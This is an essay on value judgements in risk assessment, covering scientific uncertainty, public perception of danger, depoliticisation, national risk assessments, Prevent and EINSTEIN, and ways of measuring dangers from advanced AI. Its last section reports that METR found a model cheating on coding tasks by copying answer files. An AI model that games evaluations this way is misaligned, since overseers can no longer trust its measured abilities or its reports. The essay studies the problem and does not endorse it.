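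Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, says that scientists who can't justify a probability can instead give a range, say that an outcome is possible, or explain what would follow from a particular assumption. In the dioxin case, they could publish the results for each reading of the slides and for both assumptions about low doses. His reason is that elected institutions should set a society's goals, and he thinks a handful of experts would be setting them if they built their own values into their findings.

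His example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave its authors. It distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a process that scientists barely understand to a quantity for which they can give a full probability distribution, and recommends a suitable kind of statement for each. Authors who cannot justify a precise statement should make a weaker one.

In a later book, which Betz quotes, Douglas objected that scientists who report an uncertainty must still decide that their report is accurate enough, which is again a moral judgement. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic, which officials already take for granted. He is right that such claims exist, and they are sometimes enough for a decision. If the police can say only that the chance of a bomb is between 2 and 10 percent,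 the whole range is above the station's threshold of 1 percent and below the warehouse's threshold of 20 percent, so both managers know what to do. But a secure range for hazard Y might run from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. A minister could not tell from that range whether Y causes more expected deaths than X, although she would know that the experts had left the question open.

Probabilities based on expert judgement are a harder test. Betz thinks such judgement can establish a claim if the experts have relevant experience and many of them agree, and that otherwise they should say something less precise. By that standard, the two pathogen specialists who put the yearly chance of a release at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20,000 should report both figures and leave out the average. This would improve on many security assessments, because the minister could see that her decision depended on which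 specialist she believed.

The reply works less well when an assessment contains many judgements. Ten doubtful choices, each with two reasonable answers, produce 1,024 versions of the result. No minister will read them all, so the analyst has to decide which to show her, and that depends partly on which mistakes the analyst thinks would be serious. Betz accepts that scientists may lack the time or ability to identify and report every uncertainty, but says they can still try to come close to the ideal. This is a fair defence of the ideal, but the assessment the minister receives still contains value judgements.

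Experts also have to put their uncertainty into a form that officials can use. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* likewise defends Rudner's conclusion by considering the form in which advisers must report their results. For example, the IPCC uses "likely" to mean a chance of at least 66 percent. A scientist who thinks the chance is about two-thirds has to decide whether to use the word, and may reasonably ask whether it would be worse to alarm officials or to reassure them.

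But not every judgement is a value judgement. A pathologist may call a growth cancerous simply because it looks like others she has seen, without thinking about regulation. Betz similarly notes that a scientist could settle an arbitrary choice by rolling a die. The choice would still affect whether the public or the industry suffers if she is wrong, which is why Douglas thinks she should consider the consequences. Jeffrey and Betz therefore have a good answer to the claim that experts must decide when a danger justifies action. Their answer to Douglas's claim about the choices behind the number is weaker, because officials can make those choices themselves only if someone tells them what the choices were.

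### Questions that science can pose but not answer

Some of these judgements remain because nobody can carry out the study that would replace them. In *Science and Trans-Science*, the nuclear physicist Weinberg (1972) called a question "trans-scientific" if people can ask it of science but science cannot answer it. His example was a radiation dose of 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit that standard-setting bodies then accepted. If the effect of radiation is proportional to the dose, this would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Confirming that by direct experiment at the 95 percent confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. Even at the 60 percent level it would take 195 million, which is still impractical.

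Weinberg's second example was a reactor accident with an estimated chance of 1 in 10 million per reactor-year. To check that figure directly, someone would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Analysts learned something indirectly by testing valves and pumps. Weinberg also mentions other radiation experiments, which suggested that low doses did less harm than they would if harm were proportional to dose. But analysts still have to extrapolate from this indirect evidence.

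Weinberg used the same term for two other kinds of question. Social scientists cannot reliably predict what one person will do, but President Kennedy had to guess what Khrushchev would do during the Cuban missile crisis. Scientists also cannot determine which research is most worth paying for, because that depends on what people value. More money or a cleverer experiment might answer the question about mice, but would not show which research is worth most. A letter in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg's examples mixed questions that science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet.

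The yearly chance of a pathogen release is a question of fact, even if nobody can measure it. Calling it a value judgement would suggest that one guess is as good as another. The government does make a value judgement when it has to act without knowing that chance, because it must decide whether it would be worse to prepare for a release that never comes or to be unprepared for one that does.

### Whether public fear reflects values or mistakes

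Members of the public often rank dangers differently from experts. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. The League's members also expected nuclear power to kill few people in an average year, but they thought a bad year could be disastrous. Slovic found that people also cared whether a danger was unfamiliar, dreaded or outside their control. He concluded that the public's idea of risk was richer than the experts' and included legitimate concerns that expert assessments left out.

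The legal scholar Cass Sunstein agreed that people can have good reasons to care about more than the number of deaths, such as whether the victims chose to take the risk. But he thought public fear more often comes from mistakes. People judge a danger by how easily they can remember an example, pick up alarm from one another, and pay little attention to probability when they are frightened. In one experiment, he asked law students how much they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times as large, they offered more, but far less than ten times as much.

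In 2006 Slovic, Dan Kahan and others replied that people's values also influence which facts they believe, so a government cannot easily correct their mistakes while keeping their values. Sunstein answered that a false belief is still false even if it comes from someone's culture, and that a democracy should respond to its citizens' values rather than their errors. He is right about false beliefs, but officials still need some way to tell an error from a value.

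One test is to give people the figures and see whether they change their minds. Suppose a voter ranks hazard Y above hazard X. If she thought Y happened every few decades, she was mistaken and may change her ranking when she learns the estimate. If she accepts Y has a chance of 1 in 100,000 and still thinks preventing a catastrophe is more important, she has made a value judgement, and a ranking by expected deaths overrules it. An official could then ask what she would think if the chance were 1 in 10 million. If that made no difference to her, Sunstein's explanation would become more plausible. The test is imperfect because people may distrust the official's figures, sometimes with good reason.

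Mistaken fear can also cause harm. After the September 2001 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result. A government might therefore spend money on making people feel safe to fly even if it thought their fear was exaggerated. An assessment that counted only deaths from future attacks would give the government no reason to do so.

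### Population as a stand-in for risk

An assessor can also make a value judgement by choosing a convenient substitute for something she cannot measure. After 2001 the US government gave states and cities grants to prepare for terrorism and other disasters. The law at first guaranteed each state 0.75 percent of the main grant money. Wyoming had less than 0.2 percent of the country's population, so it received far more per resident than New York. Critics wanted the government to distribute the money according to risk.

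The National Academies committee that examined the Department of Homeland Security's risk analysis in 2010 found that population mostly served as the measure of risk in these grants. The committee thought the programmes were reasonably run, given the political and practical constraints, but it called the formulas "crude models of risk". It wanted outside experts to check them for logical flaws and examine how the choice of weights affected the results. It also told FEMA, which ran the grants, to say openly that population density was the main factor in allocating them.

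Population is a useful measure because the figures are public, cities cannot easily manipulate them, and an attack in a crowded place can kill more people. But it is a poor guide to whether anyone wants to attack a city or how well protected the city is. A small town beside a large chemical plant may be in more danger than a bigger town with nothing to attack. A count of residents also leaves out commuters and tourists, who may be among the most likely victims of an attack on a city centre.

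Even the choice between population and population density can reverse a ranking. A region with 3 million people in 3,000 square kilometres ranks above a city with 1 million people in 100 square kilometres by population, but below it by density, because the city is ten times as dense. The committee's summary uses one term for the stand-in for risk and the other for the main factor in the grants.

Dividing money by population can also follow from a principle of fairness, that each resident has an equal claim to protection. A government can defend that principle without knowing where terrorists will strike. But if officials call the result a measure of risk, a town that receives little money will try to show that it is in greater danger than they think, perhaps without access to the intelligence it would need. If they instead say they are giving each resident an equal share, the town can argue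 that people living beside a chemical plant deserve more.

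## How risk assessment can take a choice out of politics

A risk assessment can end discussion of what people deserve, even when nobody intends it to. If officials are no longer willing to discuss that, the town beside the chemical plant cannot argue that its residents deserve more money.

Suppose parliament is divided over how to spend the 100 million euros in the earlier budget example. Members from rural districts want to protect the electricity grid, because they think the state has neglected their districts for years. Members from the cities want protection against a released pathogen, because disease would spread fastest in crowded flats. They disagree about who has the stronger claim to protection. To avoid a quarrel, the minister asks the civil protection agency which danger is more likely and which would do more harm. The agency's experts can answer that question without considering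 neglect, and they rank the pathogen first. The ministry's rule is to spend the money on the highest-ranked danger. When a rural member complains, the minister asks whether he has a better estimate. He doesn't, and the evidence behind the official estimate is secret. He can hire a consultant to dispute the 0.1 percent figure, but he will get no reply if he keeps talking about neglect.

Any of these steps can fail. Parliament can refuse to let the minister change the question. A second agency may rank the dangers in the opposite order, and then the minister has to choose publicly between two sets of experts. The ministry may have no rule tying the budget to the ranking, or the minister may need the rural member's vote and give him the money anyway. So the existence of a ranking is weak evidence that it settled anything.

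Assessments can affect markets and legal powers as well as budgets. Aanonsen also studied the European Union's scheme for certifying cybersecurity products, in which evaluators score how vulnerable a product is. Aanonsen argues that the scores turn disputed questions into categories that can be calculated, and that they favour some vendors over others. A company that disagrees with the scheme's idea of security still has to make its case in terms of its score.

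### Delegating a choice and denying that it exists

In 2006 two British political scientists, Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller, described three tactics of depoliticisation. A government can hand a decision to a body at arm's length from ministers, bind itself to a rule, or persuade people that it has no real choice. Examples from security are, in order, an agency that ranks dangers, a fixed formula for grants, and a minister telling parliament that the threat leaves no alternative. Flinders and Buller thought the word "depoliticisation" was slightly misleading, because the politics usually continues somewhere less visible.

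Colin Hay argued in *Why We Hate Politics* (2007) that politics is possible only where people could act differently and can deliberate about it. In his scheme, an issue can move from government to public bodies outside it, then into private life, and finally into the realm of necessity, where people treat its outcome as fate. This last stage is the most complete form of depoliticisation, whereas giving a decision to an agency is a mild form.

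Parliament can take back a choice it has delegated more easily than one it has been told does not exist. If a law lets an agency distribute grants, members of parliament know who decides, can summon the director and can repeal the law. If a minister says that the figures leave no choice and parliament believes her, parliament keeps all its formal powers but has nothing to repeal. Before its members could take the choice back, they would have to notice that the figures depended on choices.

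Governments often do both at once, because delegation is easier to defend if the agency only finds facts. *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Nonmajoritarian Institutions* (Fjørtoft 2024) applies the argument from inductive risk to unelected bodies. By that argument, a parliament that delegates fact-finding also delegates some value judgements.

Jonas Hagmann and Myriam Dunn Cavelty made a similar complaint about national risk assessments, in which a government compares the main dangers to the country. They studied the British, Dutch and Swiss assessments in 2012. According to Lidén's *National Risk Assessments* (2021), they found that governments presented these documents as objective and glossed over the political decisions, thin information and scientific uncertainty behind them. They called this paternalism, because officials were claiming protection on the population's behalf without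 involving it.

### Above ordinary politics and below it

Securitisation takes an issue out of ordinary politics by treating it as an emergency, and riskification does so by making it a matter of administration. Either can cut debate short, but emergency measures are more visible. A prime minister who closes the schools overnight may meet little opposition at first, but newspapers report the order, courts can review it, and emergency powers usually expire. Officials who manage a risk make their choices in planning assumptions and scoring guides, which seldom have an expiry date. A civil servant who doubles the expected number of casualties in an annex may redirect more money than a minister does with a speech, and is unlikely to be questioned about it.

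The same danger can be treated first as a matter for expert planners and then as an emergency. In Britain, pandemics were a matter for planners until early 2020, when Covid-19 led the government to close much of the country within weeks. Planners had not assessed restrictions on that scale, so Parliament had no assessment to debate in advance, and it had little time for debate once the emergency began.

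Administration can also leave more room for argument than an emergency does, because critics can attack a ranking once an official publishes it. Norway's 2019 assessment says that risk analyses can produce opposing views as well as support, and describes this as a benefit.

### The Nordic assessments

Political theorists make two objections to rule by experts (Holst and Christensen 2023). The democratic objection is that the people do not rule if experts make policy. The epistemic objection is that experts are hard to identify and may be biased or mistaken. *A better foundation for national security* (Lidén 2022) draws two criteria for judging national risk assessments from this debate. Epistemic reliability is whether the assessors are better than politicians and ordinary citizens at identifying the worst dangers. Political representation is whether the assessment reflects what the people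 it is meant to protect want protected.

An assessment can be accurate without representing citizens' concerns, and vice versa. A committee of forecasters might predict every disaster correctly and still ignore the harms that most citizens care about. A referendum on which dangers to prepare for would represent the voters, but they might judge the dangers poorly if they all chose whatever was in the news that week.

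Lidén applied both criteria to the assessments of Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Iceland. He found them convincing as correctives to how politicians and civil society see risk, but not reliable or representative enough to define the scope and priorities of national security policy as a whole.

The rules for what goes on the list help explain the second half of that verdict. Lidén (2021), in *Nordic Noir*, points out that heart disease, traffic accidents and poverty do far more harm than most of the catastrophes in these documents. Officials leave these three out because they happen every day and need no emergency response. They also generally leave out harm abroad and dangers that would take more than five years to develop, such as a two-degree rise in global temperature. In Norway, an event must be one that could happen tomorrow, even if officials expect it only once in 200 years.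 The extinction of other species counts only if it would quickly harm people.

These rules are sensible for an agency that has to organise ambulances and generators, but they would be an odd way to decide what a country should worry about most. The countries also differ over what they want to protect and how serious a pandemic would be.

| Country | What the assessment treats as worth protecting | How it rated a pandemic before Covid-19 |
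|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Life and health, a functioning society, the economy and environment, democracy and rights, sovereignty | Top of the list |
| Denmark | Life, health, environment, economy, property, vital functions | Top of the list |
| Norway | Life and health, nature, economy, social stability, democratic values and the capacity to govern | Top of the list |
| Finland | Vital functions, such as leadership, defence, internal security and psychological resilience | Limited impact, below a terrorist attack |
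| Iceland | Life and health, environment, property, social values | No overall rating |

Finland rated the impact of military force far above that of any other risk, while the other countries mostly left military threats to their armed forces and intelligence services. Norway and Denmark rated a nuclear accident at least as severe as Sweden and Finland did, although only Sweden and Finland have nuclear power stations. There may be good reasons for each of these differences. But because Sweden ranked pandemics and terrorism differently, a Finnish minister would have had trouble defending the claim that science had put pandemics below terrorism.

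Covid-19 partly tested the reliability of national risk rankings. Sweden, Denmark and Norway had all put pandemics at the top, but had concentrated on influenza. They expected strain on hospitals and heavy costs from sick leave, but not lockdowns. One pandemic cannot show whether the other rankings are reliable. Readers also need to know how much evidence supports each entry, and Taarup (2025), in *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile*, calls for more debate on how such reports deal with the strength of experts' knowledge.

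Lidén's verdict does not mean that governments should ignore the assessments. In *Asymmetry, disagreement and biases*, Holst and Molander examined ten worries about the knowledge of expert bodies, using the Nordic system of advisory commissions as their case. They found that the worries point to real problems, though critics often overstate them, and they think that designing the bodies better can address these problems.

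### Britain's assessment before the pandemic

British officials put pandemic influenza at the top of their list of civil emergencies from 2005 until the eve of Covid-19. In the 2014 entry, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they scored it 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood and rated the risk "very high". A 2018 briefing for a new health secretary gave the chance of a pandemic as 3 percent a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. It gave the deaths in a "reasonable worst case" as 750,000. These figures describe different events, because the 3 percent covers any pandemic, including ones like those of 1957 and 1968, which killed far fewer than 750,000 people.

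Ministers had a part in this ranking. The prime minister chairs the National Security Council, which, according to NHS Providers' summary of the hearings, *Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 week 2*, made a pandemic a "tier one" risk, among the highest priorities for national security.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024) found five major flaws in how officials had assessed risk. The first was relying too much on a single scenario. The assessments had only two entries for infectious disease in people. In 2019 the entry for pandemic influenza assumed 32.8 million people ill and 820,000 deaths. The entry for a new disease other than influenza assumed 2,000 people ill and 200 deaths, because officials had modelled it on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. The assessments therefore left out any pandemic other than influenza. The Inquiry called this a fundamental error, since SARS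 and MERS, another coronavirus disease, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

An expert committee advising the health department on the second entry in 2013 considered an outbreak of a new disease likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact more precisely. The assessment form still required estimates, and the later assessments gave a figure of 200 deaths.

The second flaw bears most directly on politics. Officials assumed that up to half the population would fall ill, and they left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effect would depend on the virus. Planners then prepared to cope with illness and deaths instead of preventing them. Whether to try to stop a pandemic is a political question, because it means weighing lives against closed schools, closed borders and lost income. The planning assumption settled that question before ministers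 discussed it. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, called the focus on coping a failure of "doctrine", and his predecessor Jeremy Hunt agreed. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed, because he thought a country also needs a plan for when everything else has failed.

The other three flaws concerned things that officials had left out:

- They did not adequately consider how one emergency causes another, or what harm the government's own response might do. In April 2022 a cross-government board noted that there was still no full assessment of the risks of lockdown, which partly accounted for a 25 percent fall in GDP between February and April 2020.
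- They paid little attention to what makes people vulnerable apart from age and illness, such as poverty.
- They did not connect the risk to what the country could do about it, such as testing people and tracing their contacts.

Scotland had its own risk assessment, but officials there had essentially replaced the British population figures with Scottish ones.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry suggested questions that ministers might have asked in advance. What response is proportionate to a disease that would kill 100 people, or 10,000, or 1 million? When do the harms of restrictions outweigh the lives they save? No epidemiologist can answer these questions from data. Whitty told the Inquiry that it was not the scientists' role to advise on the wider social, economic and political issues that elected leaders must balance. According to the Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief*, ministers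 received too narrow a range of scientific advice and often failed to challenge it. The decision therefore never reached the ministers who should have made it, even though the experts had not taken it over.

Opponents who accept the technical terms are not always more successful. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that officials used the assessment inconsistently when making decisions about prevention. He raised this twice more in 2014, and told the Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". Although he had rank, expertise and access to the classified documents, the 2019 assessment still had the flaw.

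The top ranking also did not bring the money and effort that the simple account of depoliticisation would predict. The official group responsible for pandemic influenza in England was essentially inactive for a year. Officials had only partly completed eight of the recommendations from Exercise Cygnus, a pandemic simulation held in 2016, and had not completed about six others at all. The assessment seems to have strongly influenced what planners imagined, with little effect on what the government did.

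### What the government changed

The 2022 edition of the assessment included more general pandemic scenarios. In its reply to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) said it now updates the assessment several times a year, requires departments to consider several scenarios for each risk, and has included an analysis of linked risks since 2023. It also separately assesses slow-moving dangers, such as resistance to antibiotics. In August 2023 it published its most detailed public register of risks so far, though the full assessment remains classified. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) had published a list of proposals that went further, including releasing the full scenario and evidence for every risk unless national security prevented it, and making a named minister responsible.

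The government kept the reasonable worst case as its benchmark for building general emergency capabilities. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the assessments from 2016 to 2020, had told the Inquiry that her staff realistically lacked the capacity for many pandemic scenarios. Her concern has some merit, because every extra scenario takes time that officials could spend on stockpiles or training. But one extra scenario, for a pandemic other than influenza, would have filled the most serious gap.

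The Inquiry also wanted officials to give less weight to likelihood. It agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the assessment in 2021 and recommended setting priorities mainly by impact and preparedness. The government promised to pilot an approach based on preparedness by 2026. Officials can count ventilators more easily than they can estimate the chance of a new virus, but they would still have to decide which unlikely disasters to prepare for. The 2014 and 2016 assessments excluded anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in five years. That cutoff was itself a choice, and a country that drops it needs another way to limit the list.

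### Prevent and EINSTEIN

In Britain's national assessment, officials ranked dangers that most people would recognise. Other assessors decide which people or computer traffic count as a danger. Aanonsen and Rita Augestad Knudsen (2025) compared how this happens in Britain's Prevent programme and in EINSTEIN, the US intrusion-detection system. They relied mainly on official documents and earlier research.

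Since 2015, British schools, hospitals and other public bodies have had a legal duty to report people they suspect of being radicalised. Channel, a part of Prevent, then decides who needs support. For years its staff relied heavily on a list of 22 factors. Thirteen concern engagement with a cause, including a desire for status, being at a transitional time of life and "a desire for political or moral change". Six concern the intent to cause harm, and three the capability to do it.

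The prison and probation service had developed these factors by studying convicted terrorists. Channel's staff applied them to people who had committed no crime. Of the nearly 7,000 people referred in the year to 2023, about 39 percent were under 16. Many teenagers want status and are at a transitional time of life, so finding these traits in terrorists does not show that the traits distinguish terrorists from other people. Suppose 10 of 7,000 people referred would go on to commit an attack. Assessors who flagged 9 of those 10 and a tenth of everyone else would flag 699 people who were never going to attack anyone.

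The list of factors creates a category of person, someone vulnerable to radicalisation, before anyone has planned a crime. It can also lead people to treat a political opinion as a symptom of that vulnerability. A pupil who is angry about a war may have an argument to make, and a teacher looking for signs of grievance may pass his name on instead of answering him. Assessors are supposed to use professional judgement and do not simply add up the factors. Studies have found that they like the tools and agree with one another fairly well. But this agreement does not show that they are right, and independent researchers can seldom get the data to check.

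EINSTEIN's operators also decided in advance what to look for, using signatures of known attacks. The system's second version, introduced in 2008–2009, produced about 30,000 alerts on a typical day, and staff evaluated each one. Anomaly detection, by contrast, flags unusual activity even if nobody has written a rule against it. For example, a government computer might normally send a small file to a backup server every night, then one night send a hundred times as much data to an address it has never used. An analyst would have to find out whether someone was stealing files or had merely changed the backup schedule.

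In Prevent, people decide what a risky person looks like before they assess anyone, whereas with anomaly detection they decide what an alert means after the system has raised it. Anomaly detection avoids a fixed profile of the enemy, but somebody still has to choose which data the system learns from. If an intruder was already in the network when that data was collected, the system will treat his traffic as normal.

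The contrast between Prevent and EINSTEIN is less sharp in practice than in theory. US government auditors found in 2018 that EINSTEIN had only a limited ability to identify threats by detecting anomalies, so Aanonsen and Augestad Knudsen are partly comparing what Prevent's staff did with what EINSTEIN's designers hoped to do. They also conclude that the production of security and insecurity has "little to do with real or imagined risk", which goes too far. EINSTEIN missed the SolarWinds breach, which the US government discovered in 2020. We can call that a failure only because the intruders were there whether or not the system had a category for them.

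Both programmes provoked open political dispute. A government-commissioned review of Prevent in 2023 criticised it for focusing too much on vulnerability and too little on people's own responsibility. Officials then replaced the word "vulnerability" with "susceptibility" and amended and renamed the tool, though the practical effects are uncertain. In the United States, a planned version of EINSTEIN would have used National Security Agency technology and monitored traffic through private companies. One lawyer publicly called the plan unconstitutional, and some Department of Homeland Security officials had misgivings. The planned version never went into operation, probably partly because of such objections, and the department announced a narrower one around 2013.

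### When people use numbers to reopen a dispute

Hendrik Hegemann and Martin Kahl argued in 2018 that depoliticisation has limits in EU security policy. They examined the protection of critical infrastructure and the prevention of radicalisation, two fields in which the EU might seem to govern mainly through experts and technical cooperation. The history of the infrastructure rules supports their argument, because technical language did not stop national governments from defending their powers. In 2006 the European Commission proposed a directive with a list of eleven sectors. National governments saw protecting infrastructure as largely their own business, and the directive they agreed on in 2008 covered only energy and transport. But this dispute was mostly among governments and officials, and a policy can be highly political among them without the public knowing about it.

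John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, used the methods of risk assessment against the security agencies. In 2011 they asked what the extra money that the United States had spent on homeland security since 2001, about $75 billion a year, would have to achieve to be worthwhile. They assumed that the extra measures reduced the risk by 45 percent. Against attacks that would each cause $100 million in damage, like a car bomb in Times Square, the spending breaks even when

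*n* × $100 million × 0.45 = $75 billion,

where *n* is the number of attacks that would otherwise succeed each year. The answer is 1,667, or more than four a day.

A defender of the spending could dispute the inputs. If each attack cost $200 billion, five in six years would justify the money. He could also say that citizens value feeling safe, which the calculation leaves out. But he would then have to say how large an attack he feared or how much reassurance was worth, and the public could judge his answer. Mueller and Stewart also calculated that strengthened cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, and air marshals about $180 million. Such figures let a member of Congress challenge spending on air marshals without seeming indifferent to terrorism.

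Critics could use these figures, as they could use Iraq Body Count's tallies. Mueller and Stewart were professors who could argue in technical terms, but their figures are little help to somebody who objects to air marshals for other reasons. Their calculations also did not lead the government to abandon the spending.

Assessors can also draw attention to a choice that politicians are neglecting. Lidén observes that European national risk assessments consistently included pandemics while public attention was on terrorism. The World Economic Forum's survey-based report on global risks, which drew on far more expertise from insurance and business, did not highlight pandemics. A member of parliament who wanted a debate on masks or hospital beds in 2018 could have quoted her government's own ranking. Without it, she would have had to persuade colleagues to spend money on a danger that few of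 them thought about. The ranking made political debate easier, although few politicians took the opportunity.

### How to tell a depoliticised choice from an administered one

Officials make thousands of decisions, such as how thick the paint on a runway should be, that were never political because nobody wants to argue about them. To show that an assessment took a choice out of politics, a researcher would need evidence that people disagreed about priorities, or would have if they had known the alternatives, and that the assessment changed what happened to that disagreement.

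She could start with parliamentary records. If members argued about who deserved protection before the ranking appeared, and afterwards argued only about the estimates, that would support the account at the start of this section. Minutes might show a chairman dismissing an objection about fairness because it was not evidence. Budgets would show whether spending changed when the ranking did, and whether a new government with different values changed it. She would also need a comparison, such as a similar country without a ranking, because something other than the ranking may have changed the debate.

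Silence is the hardest evidence to interpret, since people may be quiet because they agree. The researcher could describe the alternatives to members of parliament and see whether they object. If they say they would have chosen differently but thought there was no alternative, the assessment, or the way ministers presented it, probably kept them from seeing that they had a choice.

By these standards, Prevent as a policy is a poor example, because people have argued about it loudly for years. A pupil's referral may be a better one, since the pupil can rarely help decide which traits count against him. In the British pandemic case, the documents show that planners assumed the disease would spread, an assumption two former health secretaries later rejected. But there is little sign of an earlier public debate for the assessment to end. The assessment helped keep the choice out of politics,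 though ministers could have raised it at any time. There is also evidence that the ranking did not dictate the budget.

The Nordic countries could provide stronger evidence. Finland wants its national risk assessment to be the basis for preparedness planning at every level, while Denmark uses its own mainly to raise awareness. Norway requires its authorities to take risk assessments into account, but its auditor general has repeatedly found fundamental shortcomings in how they carry out the policy. The case for depoliticisation would be stronger if Finnish politicians stopped arguing about priorities after their assessment gained this role and Danish politicians did not. However, Finland's long border with Russia might also explain such agreement.

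## Measuring the danger from advanced AI

British officials could estimate the chance of a pandemic from past pandemics. There is no comparable record of catastrophes from advanced AI, so assessors start by testing how well an AI model does particular tasks. Most of the models they worry about are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out some long tasks without help.

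A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Suppose one shows that a model answers questions about viruses better than most virologists do. To judge the danger, an assessor must also estimate uplift, which is how much the model improves somebody's chance of making a dangerous virus compared with using the internet and textbooks. She must then estimate how many people would try to make one, and how many would die if one of them succeeded.

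Suppose ten people would attempt an attack each year, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year. If an AI model doubles each person's chance, it adds another 10. It would add 100 if 100 people would try, and 1 if only one would. An assessor could measure the uplift perfectly and still not know how many people would try. The model might also lead people to try who otherwise never would have, and no test of the model can show how many.

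| Step | What researchers can measure | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model's score on a set of tasks | Which tasks to set and what counts as success |
| Uplift | How often people succeed with and without the model | Whether the result applies to newer models and other users |
| Misuse | Past attacks, where somebody recorded them | How many people would try, and how AI changes that |
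| Harm | Losses from past attacks | Losses from attacks unlike any in the past |

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

In most earlier studies of uplift in biology, people planned laboratory work on paper, and the few studies that used a real laboratory were very small or short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous answers.

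The tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

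The trial does not show that AI made no difference. The researchers planned it on the assumption that about 19 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other would finish. So few did that a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 percent interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

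Hong and colleagues then used a statistical model to combine the three core tasks with a pipetting exercise and a measurement of RNA. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because they chose the method after seeing how few people had finished. If the upper end of the interval applied to a whole project, AI would add about 16 deaths a year to the ten in the earlier example. This uncertainty is smaller than the uncertainty about how many people would try.

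The trial does show that people expected too much of these models. In a companion study, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had forecast that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. That would have meant about 21 people in the AI group, but only 4 finished. A model can evidently do very well on written biology questions without helping many novices complete the laboratory work.

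The models tested are now more than a year old, and novices may also become better at using AI. A null result goes out of date faster than a positive one. If the trial had found a large uplift, newer models would probably provide at least as much. Since it found none, someone has to repeat it with newer models, and this trial took six months to get from its last session to publication.

The choice of participants also matters. A trained biologist might gain more from the same model than a novice would, because she can spot wrong answers that a novice would follow. An assessor who worries mainly about trained biologists therefore learns little from this trial. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but they also stopped participants from asking other people for help. They warn against treating their result as a worst case.

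The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several large AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. However, the researchers registered the trial before it began and fixed their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. Both steps made it harder for anyone to shape the main result.

### One model with three scores

The first step, the test itself, can also depend on a judgement. METR, a non-profit research group, measures a model's "time horizon" with more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The time horizon is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the figure does not measure how long the model runs. A model with a time horizon of ten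 hours may finish a task that would take a person ten hours in minutes.

In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, and found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. Suppose a task asks for a program that solves a puzzle, and the model finds the file of answers and copies it. METR normally counts such an attempt as a failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Research & Development World gives the results under three rules:

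- If cheating counts as failure, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours.
- If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the attempts also removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

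The right way to score a copied answer depends on what the assessor wants to know. An employer who needs a working program would count it as a failure. Someone worried about a model escaping human control might be more alarmed by the cheating than by an honest success, because it shows the model looks for ways around its instructions. But copying an answer doesn't show that the model could have done the task, so counting it as a success exaggerates its skill. The pathologists who read the dioxin slides had a similar problem with borderline growths. In METR's case, one decision about borderline attempts moved the result from a day and a half of human work to nearly seven weeks.

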